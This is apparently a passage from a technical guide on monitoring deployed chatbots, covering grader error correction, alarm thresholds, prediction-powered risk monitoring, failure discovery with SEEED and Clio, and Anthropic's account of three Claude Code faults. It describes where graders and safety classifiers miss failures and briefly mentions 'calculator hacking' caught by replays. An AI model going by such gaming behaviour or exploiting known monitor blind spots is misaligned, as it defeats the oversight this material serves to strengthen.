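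The experiment also suggests that a model is worse at detecting faults it can't fix by itself. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected reply 88% of the time when it could fix the fault alone, and 72% when it had needed the complaint to do so. A grader built on the response model may therefore miss that model's mistakes.

A team can use complaints to choose which conversations to review, and can show its grader both the reply and the user's next message. It shouldn't count every complaint as a failure, because some reflect personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. In real conversations, a model judged only 48% of the complaints relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. New users may also complain more or less readily than earlier ones, so the team should compare complaint rates within each group.

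### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A grader can mark far more conversations than people can read, but it makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The share of all conversations it flags is therefore

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

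Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as graders, with both error rates estimated from conversations that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation and the estimate's margin of error.

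Suppose a grader flags 0.5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%. The true failure rate is then (0.005 − 0.002) / (0.8 − 0.002), or about 0.38%. An update then gives the chatbot a new style, perhaps more apologetic, that the grader more often mistakes for a failure. If specificity falls to 99.6%, the flagged rate rises by 40%, to about 0.7%, even though the chatbot fails no more often.

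| Per 100,000 conversations | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 376 | 376 |
| Real failures flagged | 301 | 301 |
| Good conversations flagged | 199 | 398 |
| All flags | 500 | 699 |
| Share of flags that are real | 60% | 43% |

If the team keeps using the old specificity, the correction makes this worse, putting the new failure rate at 0.63%, an apparent rise of two-thirds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader treats them all alike. A team therefore has to remeasure the grader's error rates after every update to the chatbot or the grader.

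#### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the grader is more likely to flag a failure than a good conversation, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If the grader barely meets this condition, the denominator is so small that tiny errors in the inputs greatly change the result.

Low sensitivity is a practical problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that graders for agents that carry out transactions over several turns caught only about 20% of failure patterns. At that sensitivity, the same flagged rate of 0.5% would mean a true rate of 1.5%, four times as high as with the better grader. In one part of the study the grader flagged nothing, which gives almost no information about how often the agent failed.

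Specificity is hard to measure precisely when failures are rare. If people label 1,000 good conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged two, its estimated specificity is 99.8%. But the 95% confidence interval for the false flag rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. If the grader flags 0.5% of conversations, the true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.6%. A team should include this uncertainty in its margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, does this by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the papers and new plausible values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. A chatbot team could do the same but resample users instead of papers.

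The team can find out whether specificity has changed with less work by reading flagged conversations. In the example, the share of flags that are real falls from 60% to 43%. By the formula for comparing two groups, about 130 flags from each version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting this drop. Measuring the fall in specificity directly would take almost 12,000 good conversations from each version. Multiplying the flagged rate by the share of flags that are real gives 0.3% for both versions, so the rate of failures that the grader catches has not changed.

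This doesn't reveal the failures that the grader misses. In the example, it misses 75 among 99,500 unflagged conversations, or about one in 1,300, so reading a random sample would mostly waste the reviewers' time. If users complained in 2% of these conversations, and those contained half of the missed failures, reviewers who read only the ones with complaints would find a failure in about one of every 50. The team would still need a random sample of the rest to estimate the total.

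When some conversations are more likely to be reviewed than others, the team has to weight each reviewed conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this method for rare violations of a platform's rules. It also recommends measuring the grader's errors on a subsample drawn the same way. The riskiest items may be the hardest to judge, in which case a convenient set of examples would give the wrong error rates.

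### Setting an alarm

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect quickly when a stream of data starts to behave differently. In the general form that Xie gives, the team reduces each new batch of conversations to a score, calculates a statistic W from all the scores so far, and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a limit b. With a higher limit, the team gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

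The choice of W matters too. Suppose a grader normally flags 20 of the 20,000 conversations that a team samples each week. The team could raise an alarm whenever a single week has 33 or more flags, the limit from the staged release example. If nothing changes, this causes a false alarm about once every four years. But if a fault raises the average to 25 flags a week, the team will wait about 14 weeks for the alarm.

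A running total detects small, lasting changes sooner than a single-week limit does. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this method in 1954. The team picks a number between the normal and the worrying rate, here 22.5. Each week it adds the number of flags minus 22.5 to the total, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. In normal weeks the total stays near zero, but after the change it grows by 2.5 a week on average. With a limit of about 16 on the total, false alarms are roughly as rare as before, and the average time to detect the change falls from 14 weeks to about seven. The single-week limit is slightly faster if the rate suddenly doubles, so it makes sense to use both.

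#### Why ordinary tests mislead

Many teams would compare each category's weekly rate with its normal rate and raise an alarm when p is below 0.05. A team that tests 20 categories every week makes 1,040 comparisons a year, so it should expect about 52 false alarms even if nothing changes. People who get a false alarm every week will soon stop investigating the alarms.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about one a year. For a category that normally has 20 flags a week, the alarm then goes off at 36. If the rate doubles, the alarm still has about a 76% chance of going off in the first week. A rise to 30 flags a week takes more than six weeks to detect on average.

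Repeatedly running an ordinary test on all the data since release doesn't solve the problem, because a team that never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm even if the chatbot never changes. The chance of a false alarm is already 19% after ten looks at the 5% level, as noted in the previous section, and it rises with each new look.

These calculations also assume that normal weeks differ only by chance. But holidays and news events change what people ask, and failure rates can vary considerably while the same model is in service. If the weekly count varied twice as much as it would by chance alone, the 36-flag limit would cause roughly 40 false alarms a year across 20 categories. A team should therefore base its limits on the variation it has seen in past weeks. Conversations are also not independent, as Xie points out, so the team should count 15 flags from one person as one affected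 user.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines many cheap machine labels with a few human ones, and lets a team check the result as often as it likes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. By "risk" they mean the average of any measure of error between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers. It works as follows:

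1. **Measure the normal risk.** Before release, the team labels a random sample of ordinary cases and calculates an upper bound on the normal risk. In the experiments, this bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low.
2. **Choose a tolerance.** The team decides how far the risk may rise before the change counts as harmful. The normal risk plus this tolerance is the limit.
3. **Collect two kinds of labels.** At each step, a person labels one new case and a machine labels 15 others. The machine also labels the case that the person checked.
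4. **Correct the machine's labels.** Suppose the machine marks 12% of the unread cases as wrong. On the cases that people also checked, it marks 10% and they mark 14%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (14% − 10%) = 16%.
5. **Decide how much to trust the machine.** A weight reduces the machine's influence if its labels have not followed the human ones closely. The method calculates this weight from the previous 60 steps only, because using the current labels could bias the estimate.
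6. **Compare the bounds.** The method averages the estimates from all steps since release and calculates a lower bound on the average risk. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the normal risk plus the tolerance.

In the experiments, the chance that the lower bound is ever too high is at most 20%, however long the monitoring continues. Together with the 5% from the first step, this limits the chance of any false alarm to 25% over the whole life of the system. An ordinary 5% test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check, so its total chance of a false alarm can rise above 25% with repeated checks.

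The fourth step also solves the problem of the chatbot's new style, because the team doesn't have to assume that the grader's error rates have stayed the same. If the grader starts to flag more good conversations, the correction accounts for the change by using human labels from the same period.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions from public exams and other benchmarks. From step 200, they introduced questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a similar method that used only the human labels.

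The machine labels shortened the delay from 250 steps to 220, a small gain for 15 machine labels at every step. A better grader helped more. With the method's adjustable weight, the alarm came at step 450 when GPT‑4.1 supplied the labels and at step 509 when a much smaller model did. With a fixed weight, the small model's alarm came at step 528, almost no earlier than with human labels alone. In a test with images, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800, while a method without human labels never raised one.

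If a chatbot team has people label 100 conversations a week, it could collect 220 labels in just over two weeks. But Zhang and colleagues caused the deterioration by making the questions much harder, and a smaller deterioration would take longer to detect.

#### Assumptions

Zhang and colleagues' limit on false alarms does not assume that the machine labels are accurate or that the data change in any particular way. They describe it as free of assumptions, but it does require that the cases in each step are independent, that the human and machine labels come from the same random traffic, and that the human labels are correct. A team that had people label only complaints would break the second condition. The third is harder to meet for a chatbot than for the benchmarks, which had answer keys, because reviewers can disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was good.

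The average since release can also be slow to reveal a late deterioration. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate is 1% for a year and then jumps to 3%, and the team tolerates a rise of 1 point. The average will not pass 2% for another year, even if the team knows every week's rate exactly. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration and mention others that look for momentary violations. A team can restart the average at each update, or every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

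The method is poorly suited to rare failures. With 1,000 labels, one of the simpler bounds in the paper adds 3.9 percentage points to the normal risk, which would turn a measured rate of 0.4% into an upper bound of 4.3%. The experiments use a tighter bound, but 1,000 conversations would still contain only about four failures. The method works better for common problems, such as replies that don't answer the question. For rare ones, a team has to count the grader's flags and check them.

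### A monitoring plan

The following plan is for a chatbot that has a million weekly users and graders that check for 20 kinds of failure. The numbers are starting points, and a smaller company would have to accept longer delays or watch for fewer kinds of failure.

Each week, the team draws 20,000 users at random and runs the graders on one conversation from each. A group with 5% of users will supply about 1,000 of these conversations, which would include only about one failure if the failure rate is one in 1,000. The team should therefore draw another 5,000 users from each group it has decided to watch and combine the results over four weeks. This gives about 24,000 conversations for a group of that size, roughly enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from one in 1,000. When calculating the overall rate, the team weights each group by its real share of users. For dangerous failures,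 such as encouraging self-harm, the grader should run on all the traffic the team is allowed to examine, because the team wants to find each case as well as estimate the rate.

**Human review.** People read 400 conversations a week:

| Conversations | Per week | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, at most one per user | 100 | Overall quality, using prediction-powered monitoring |
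| Flagged by a grader | 200 | The share of flags that are real |
| Not flagged, but the user complained or rephrased | 100 | Failures that the graders miss |

At five minutes per conversation, this review takes 33 hours, or most of one person's working week. The reviewers should not know what the grader decided, and two of them should read some of the same conversations so the team can measure how often they agree. The 200 flagged conversations include only about ten per category, so if one category's rate jumps after an update, the team should immediately read about 130 of its flags. If the weekly sample has fewer than that, the grader has to run on more conversations.

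**Thresholds.** For each of the 20 categories, the team sets a single-week limit that ordinary variation would exceed 0.1% of the time, and keeps a running total to catch slower changes. The single-week limits should cause about one false alarm a year across all the categories. Testing every category in each of five groups every four weeks adds 1,300 comparisons a year and, at the same threshold, slightly more than one false alarm. One confirmed dangerous reply is enough to start an investigation, without any statistical threshold.

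**Responding to an alarm.** The team first reads the flagged conversations to check whether the failures are real. It then reruns the grader on stored conversations from before the alarm. If the grader flags more of them than it did the first time, the grader has changed. Next, the team recalculates the failure rate with last month's mix of users, to see whether growth in one group of users explains the rise. If the chatbot has become worse at the same kind of conversation, the team can return to an older version, switch off one feature or send certain conversations to a person while it looks for the cause. These graders check only for the 20 defined kinds of failure, so a month without alarms doesn't rule out a new kind.

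**Privacy.** Monitoring means that reviewers read what users believed they were telling only a machine. Ponnusamy and colleagues used anonymised logs, but removing account names is not enough for a chatbot, because users type their names, employers and illnesses into the conversation. The team should remove such details before a reviewer sees the text, limit who can open it, and delete it after a fixed period. For most purposes, the team can keep only the weekly counts. It should also test its graders on the edited text, because missing details can mislead them.

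Some conversations, such as temporary chats, will be off limits for monitoring, as they were for OpenAI's replays. The team should report what share of traffic these conversations make up. If the terms allow automatic checks, a grader can count failures in them without storing the text or showing it to anyone. But nobody can check the grader's results, so the team can't tell a rise in failures from a rise in false alarms.

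## Discovering failures that nobody has defined

To find a kind of failure that graders haven't been told to check for, someone has to look for bad replies without a list of failure types, work out what some of them have in common, and write a definition. Language models can do part of this work, but researchers have tested them on it much less than on counting known failures.

### What a grader leaves out

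*Catching One in Five*, the study of graders for ordering agents, shows how a failure can go unrecorded even when the grader describes it. Researchers at the company Lumivate examined their own product, which takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its grader could mark a conversation down for misreading the customer's intent, using the wrong brand voice or personalising poorly. People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring problems, 15 of which fitted none of these categories. Eight of those 15 involved losing track of the order, for example by treating an item as in the cart when it wasn't.

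In 125 of 220 test conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described a problem with the order or its confirmation, and the grader had filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent's tone was the problem. The notes also had no effect on the pass-or-fail check, which ignored the grader's scores. This is one small company's product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The remedy takes little work. A team can give the grader a heading for problems that fit nowhere else and have somebody read what it writes there.

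More headings won't help if the grader doesn't have the facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares graders given only a model's output with graders also given the underlying facts. On one collection of labelled answers, the best grader without the facts had a balanced accuracy of 59%, and the worst grader with them had 78%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. A grader for an ordering agent therefore needs the menu, the cart and the record of tool calls as well as the conversation.

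A general chatbot can fail in far more ways than a narrow product, for which a fixed list of failures may be enough. *ToolCritic* (2025), for example, defines eight kinds of mistake an assistant can make with its tools, and a human evaluation found no others.

### Automated Error Discovery

Petrak and colleagues describe a procedure for finding new kinds of failure, which they call Automated Error Discovery. It starts with known error types, each with a name, a definition and example dialogues. A detector then has to group new dialogues by error type, including types it saw no examples of in training. Machine-learning researchers call this problem generalised category discovery. If a group matches no known type, a language model writes a name and definition for it, and the new type joins the list. Petrak and colleagues suggest a minimum group size, because otherwise the list could fill up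 with types that barely differ.

Their detector, SEEED, works in six steps:

1. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters summarises the dialogue in at most 250 characters, giving extra weight to any error in the last reply. It gets no definitions, so that the detector doesn't learn to rely on the wording of the known types.
2. Two copies of BERT, a small language model, compute embeddings of the dialogue and the summary. Another layer combines the two into one.
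3. Training on the known types moves dialogues with the same error closer together and dialogues with different errors further apart.
4. For each training dialogue, SEEED adds one example of the same type and one of a different type. It prefers examples that a trial clustering put in the wrong group, since these have the most to teach.
5. A soft clustering method groups the dialogues. A dialogue can belong partly to several clusters, whereas ordinary k-means clustering has to choose one.
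6. For a new type, Llama reads up to ten of the dialogues with their summaries, along with three existing definitions as a guide to style. It then writes a name and a short definition.

The third step combines two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. One is the usual penalty for giving a known error the wrong label. The other is a contrastive loss, which for dialogue i is

L(i) = −log [ Σⱼ exp(−d(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)/τ) ].

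Here j runs over the dialogues in the batch with the same error as i, and k runs over all the others in the batch, whatever their error. The distance between two dialogues is d, and τ controls how quickly the influence of distant dialogues fades. If two dialogues have different errors, SEEED subtracts a margin of 0.3 from their distance, so they count as closer than they are and training has to push them further apart. (The paper calls d a similarity, but the formula has the intended effect only if it is a distance.)

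Suppose a dialogue has one neighbour with the same error at a distance of 0.4 and one with a different error at 0.6, and τ is 0.5. Without the margin, the loss is 0.51. With it, the second neighbour is treated as 0.3 away, and the loss rises to 0.80. Training therefore keeps separating the two errors when it might otherwise have stopped.

#### Results with hidden types

Few collections of dialogues have labels for many kinds of error, and Petrak and colleagues used three:

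- FEDI-Error has 8,433 machine-written dialogues, deliberately written to contain errors, in which users want a task done or a question answered from a document.
- Soda-Eval has 18,543 labelled examples from machine-written everyday conversations.
- ABCEval has only 394 examples, but they come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

Each collection has nine error types. The researchers hid two, four or six of them during training, which they describe as 25%, 50% and 75%. They repeated each test with three random choices of hidden types. They compared SEEED with GPT‑4o and with three methods built to sort users' requests by purpose. The table shows how often each method correctly classified dialogues with a hidden type.

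| | Types hidden | GPT‑4o | KNN-Contrastive | SynCID | LOOP | SEEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error | 25% | 11% | 37% | 20% | 19% | 34% |
| | 50% | 17% | 21% | 21% | 16% | 22% |
| | 75% | 17% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| ABCEval | 25% | 25% | 30% | 68% | 63% | 68% |
| | 50% | 42% | 47% | 64% | 43% | 62% |
| | 75% | 49% | 44% | 50% | 37% | 50% |
| Soda-Eval | 25% | 0% | 20% | 26% | 31% | 39% |
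| | 50% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 16% | 30% |
| | 75% | 31% | 19% | 28% | 17% | 32% |

SEEED has the best result in five of the nine tests, ties for first in two and comes second in the other two. Its largest lead over the next best method is 8 points, on Soda-Eval with 25% hidden and on FEDI-Error with 75% hidden. Random guessing would score about 11%.

A method could do well on hidden types by neglecting the known ones, so Petrak and colleagues also report the H-score. This is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known types, K, and on unknown types, U:

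H = 2KU / (K + U).

The H-score is low if accuracy on either known or hidden types is low. With 25% of types hidden on Soda-Eval, GPT‑4o got 33% on known types and 0% on hidden ones, so its H-score is zero, although the average of the two is 16.5%. SEEED has the best H-score in eight of the nine tests and ties in the other, a more consistent lead than on hidden types alone.

To see which parts of SEEED matter, Petrak and colleagues removed them one after another on FEDI-Error. Accuracy on hidden types fell from 31% to 29% without soft clustering, then to 26% without the selected examples, 22% without the margin, 19% without the contrastive loss and 16% without the summaries. Each part seems to help, but the size of each drop depends on the order of removal. The initial 31% is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where SEEED's accuracy on FEDI-Error averages 27%.

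The definitions are often close to the originals. For the hidden type "Ignore", which covers replies that don't address a question, Llama wrote "Off-Topic Response", and for "Antisocial" it wrote "Disrespectful". Petrak and colleagues compared the definitions by reading them and report no score. Some definitions are based on very few cases. ABCEval's test set has only one dialogue in which the chatbot contradicts its partner, and the definition based on it mentions memory lapses and repetitive questions.

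SEEED was much better at discovering new kinds of request. It correctly classified 83% of questions with a hidden topic from the programming site Stack Overflow, compared with 66% for LOOP. A single question is easier to sort than an error that may depend on the whole conversation. This result may be more immediately useful to a team whose users are changing, because the same method could reveal a user purpose that the team's topic categories leave out.

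#### What hiding labels can test

SEEED's results are good evidence that a detector can learn from known errors to group some unfamiliar ones, but much weaker evidence that it would find the failures introduced by an update. Petrak and colleagues created unknown types by hiding labels, so the hidden errors came from the same collection, chatbots and kinds of user as the known ones. An update could also change the length and style of every reply, and the detector might group dialogues by those changes instead of by error.

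Every test dialogue also ended in an error. SEEED has no category for a good reply, so if a team ran it on ordinary traffic, it would assign an error type to every conversation. The team would first need another tool to filter for suspicious replies, and SEEED would miss any error that the filter missed. The researchers also gave the clustering method the number of error types in advance, which a team looking for unknown failures can't know.

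SEEED's clusters are quite mixed. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true types and about 0 for random grouping, was between 0.12 and 0.29. A team can discover a failure without having every case in the right cluster, but it may struggle to see a pattern if most of the conversations in a cluster show something else.

ABCEval is the most realistic collection, but it has only 44 test dialogues. With 25% of types hidden, the three runs included 9, 6 and 10 dialogues with a hidden type. One more correct answer would change a run's accuracy on these dialogues by at least 10 points, so a 2-point difference between SEEED and SynCID doesn't show that either is better.

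Petrak and colleagues gave GPT‑4o the definitions of all nine error types, including the hidden ones, and withheld only the examples, so the comparison with GPT‑4o doesn't test whether language models overlook errors that their instructions don't name. Its low scores show that it was bad at sorting errors into these types. It scored only 15% to 19% on the known types in FEDI-Error, some of which are hard to tell apart. For instance, "Ignore Request" and "Ignore Expectation" both describe a chatbot that doesn't do what the user wants. GPT‑4o often included the right type in its top three answers. A better test is Phi‑4, a small model trained only on the known types. It often replied "No Error Found", an answer that never occurred in its training data.

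SEEED relies on a language model to write a summary that points out the error without a list of error types. When Petrak and colleagues replaced Llama with a DeepSeek model trained to reason, accuracy on hidden types rose in six of the nine tests and fell in three. Better language models might therefore improve SEEED or make much of it unnecessary.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models or a real update. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tests newer models on errors in dialogue summaries, but its prompts specify the errors. *GRACE* (2026) is more relevant. It had Qwen3.5‑27B criticise steps of reasoning without a list of errors, then sorted the criticisms into eight categories. When Gemma‑4‑31B criticised the same steps, its criticisms fell into these categories in similar proportions. In the part about staying faithful to a given text, the proportions were within three points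 for each category. This suggests that newer models can describe errors in their own words and that the categories don't just reflect how one model phrases its criticisms, although both models could still overlook the same errors.

### Clustering real conversations

Anthropic groups real conversations without deciding in advance what it will find. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system, which works as follows:

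1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio computes embeddings of the answers and uses k-means to group similar ones, often into thousands of clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A language model gives each remaining cluster a title and a summary, and another check removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
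5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from a broad subject to a narrow one.

Clio handled most conversations correctly in tests. When Anthropic staff checked 200 conversations by hand, 96% of the summaries were accurate, although summaries of long conversations sometimes left out a request. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't belong there. On 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, Clio identified the correct topic from 20 broad topics 94% of the time. On chats about harmful subjects, it identified the correct topic from 18 topics 84% of the time.

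In the test that produced the 94%, the researchers gave Clio the 20 broad topics and it only had to match its own small clusters to them, so the figure doesn't measure discovery. The topics also describe what users asked, and nobody has shown that Clio recovers types of bad reply equally well. A team that wants to find failures should at least change the question in the first step to what, if anything, went wrong. *FailureScope* (2026) supports this. In its study of 1,253 difficult tasks and 18 models, which models failed a task was more useful for grouping failures than the text of the task, although the groups were only weakly separated.

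In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so, to look for surprises. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped Anthropic refine its safety measures, but they don't say which failures Clio revealed.

The researchers also checked existing graders, in this case Anthropic's safety classifiers. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared its average rating for each cluster with how often the classifiers flagged that cluster. Where the two disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A chatbot team could compare user complaints with its own graders' flags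 in the same way, and read the clusters where complaints are common but flags are rare.

Clio is poorly suited to finding rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. Finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would then take a sample of at least 500,000, even if every case ended up in the same cluster. At the 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, that sample would cost only about $244. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, the sample would have to be at least 50 million, which would cost about $24,000.

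The minimum size protects people with unusual problems, but they are also the most likely to reveal an unusual failure. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum and the final privacy check, and can link the results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. A team that makes the same exception should decide beforehand who can use it and for what.

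### Automated audits

An automated audit uses a language model to look for failures one conversation at a time, or to create situations in which they may occur. It can find a failure before users do, as the audit of replayed conversations would have done with calculator hacking. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) searched for failures in assistants that answer questions about meetings. It found at least one failure by GPT‑5.2‑chat in each of 20 transcripts, with an average failure rate of 5.2%, compared with 10.1% for GPT‑4.1. About 27% of GPT‑5.2‑chat's failures were severe, compared with 19% of GPT‑4.1's, so the rate of severe failures fell only from about 1.9% to 1.4%. These rates come from an adaptive search, so they can't be used to predict how often ordinary users will see a failure.

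This search targeted answers that misrepresent the meeting or leave out something important. That target is broader than a list of precise failures, but an audit using it would still not look for, for example, an answer that is accurate but insulting.

After a search turns up individual failures, the team still needs to find what they have in common. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups them by how the model failed, using a clustering method that leaves out failures that fit no group. Unlike SEEED, it doesn't need the number of failure types in advance. For cases at the edge of a group, it also finds a similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model then uses both kinds of example to describe the failure. The correct answers matter because a description based only on failures may include features that correct answers also have.

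### Reading conversations, and when to stop

People are slower than these methods, but can find a failure that no summary mentions. Some failures are visible only when a reader compares messages that are far apart. In one test from *Catching One in Five*, a customer asks for the total price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine and then says "just confirm my order". A reader has to go back three turns to see what the customer is confirming.

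Reviewers also make mistakes. In the study's largest review, one reviewer examined each family of scenarios, and a second check tried to refute every finding. The reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and 85 survived the second check. Without it, the team could have written graders for dozens of problems that didn't exist or that nobody could confirm.

Reviewers can't be sure they have found every type of failure, but they can estimate how often the types they haven't found occur. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does this by counting the types that have appeared exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably more that haven't appeared at all. Suppose a team reads 2,000 random conversations and finds 14 types of failure, six of them only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new type is then roughly 6/2,000, or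 0.3%. In a service with a million conversations a week, about 3,000 would contain a type of failure that the team has never seen.

This is only an estimate, and a team that recalculates it after every conversation and stops when it looks low will tend to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it. The idea is to bet against the claim that the chance of a new type is at least u. After each conversation, the gambler's money is multiplied by

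1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 if the conversation contains a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A twentyfold gain would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false.

With u = 0.3% and λ = 1, the money grows by 0.3% after each conversation without a new type, so it takes 1,000 such conversations to grow twentyfold, the same number the 3/p rule gives. The full method needs more conversations, because the chance of a new type falls whenever the team finds one, and nobody knows in advance which discovery will be the last for a while. The method therefore keeps starting new bets with small parts of the money. On real sessions with coding agents, it gave Li and colleagues a lower limit than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

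The result depends on how finely the team divides failures. If it puts everything under "unhelpful reply", it will soon stop finding new types and the limit will be reassuringly low. The result also applies only to the population the conversations came from. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a known difference between test conversations and real ones, but a team rarely knows how its future users will differ. The team should start counting again after an update or a large change in users.

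### From odd replies to a permanent test

Suppose a health insurer updates its chatbot so it can look up a customer's policy. In the same month, many more people start asking it about cover for an elderly parent. None of the existing graders flags a problem.

The team takes 20,000 conversations from before the update and 20,000 from after it. For each conversation, a language model writes one sentence describing what, if anything, went wrong. The prompt lists no failure types. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used this method to collect 700 descriptions of failed tasks and sort them into 16 themes. The team then clusters the descriptions from both periods together. One cluster has 6 conversations from before the update and 49 from after. That split is far too uneven to be chance, even if the team looked at 100 clusters.

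Two people read all 55 conversations in full to identify the failure. In 44 of them, the user asked about someone else's insurance cover and the chatbot answered from the user's own policy. These questions concerned dental work, glasses and physiotherapy, so clustering by topic would have separated them. The other 11 conversations contained unrelated mistakes.

The team then checks its existing list. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs a language model to add a category only if no existing one describes the cause of the failure at the right level of detail. "Misread request" would cover these cases, but it is too broad to test. The team calls the new type "answers for the wrong person" and defines it:

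- It is a failure if the user asks about another person's cover and the answer relies on the user's own policy without saying so.
- It is not a failure if the chatbot asks whose policy the user means, or explains that it can see only the user's.

The name of a new failure category describes something a reader can observe, since a name such as "poor understanding" would fit almost any mistake. Two people then apply the category's definition to the same 100 conversations and revise it if they often disagree. They can give cases that remain unclear a separate label, like the "Hard to Analyze" category in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), so that these cases don't distort the new category.

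**Building the grader.** The team gives the grader the definition, several failures and several similar conversations that went well. The grader also needs to be shown which policy the chatbot looked up, because the reply alone may seem correct. Suppose 60 of the 20,000 new conversations contain the failure, including 16 that the clustering missed. If the grader finds 85% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations, it flags 51 real failures and about 400 good conversations. If the team first selects the 1,000 conversations that mention another person, and these include all 60 failures, the false flags fall to about 19 and almost three-quarters of the flags are real.

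The team writes 40 test prompts with invented customers and policies, so that no real person's medical details end up in a test file. In 30 of them, the user asks about a parent, child, partner or friend, sometimes mentioning that person only in an earlier message. In the other 10, users clearly ask about themselves. The team uses these 10 to detect a chatbot that avoids the failure by asking every user whose policy they mean.

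The team runs each prompt several times on the current version, which should fail many of the first 30. If it passes nearly all of them, the prompts lack something from the real conversations, and the team has to find it. Once the test reproduces the failure, the team adds the test to the regression suite and the grader to the weekly monitoring and the next replay.

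## Tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it

After recognising a failure, a team has to find which change caused it. This is hard when several changes overlap, because each one causes different problems for different users at different times. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had three overlapping faults in spring 2026, and Anthropic published a detailed account of them on 23 April.

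### Three faults in Claude Code

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. Longer reasoning generally gives better results, but in Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". A small average loss in tests can include a large loss on the hardest tasks.

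On 26 March, a bug began to erase Claude's reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. To make repeated requests cheaper, Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the text it has already processed, called a cache, which expires when a user is away for long enough. A shorter history would cost less to process again, so Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Without a record of why it had chosen its approach, Claude seemed forgetful, repeated itself and used tools oddly. The constant deletions also made the cache useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

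On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Combined with other edits to the prompt, this line made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Anthropic says the model's wordiness also helps it with hard problems, so the limit may have cut useful reasoning as well as padding.

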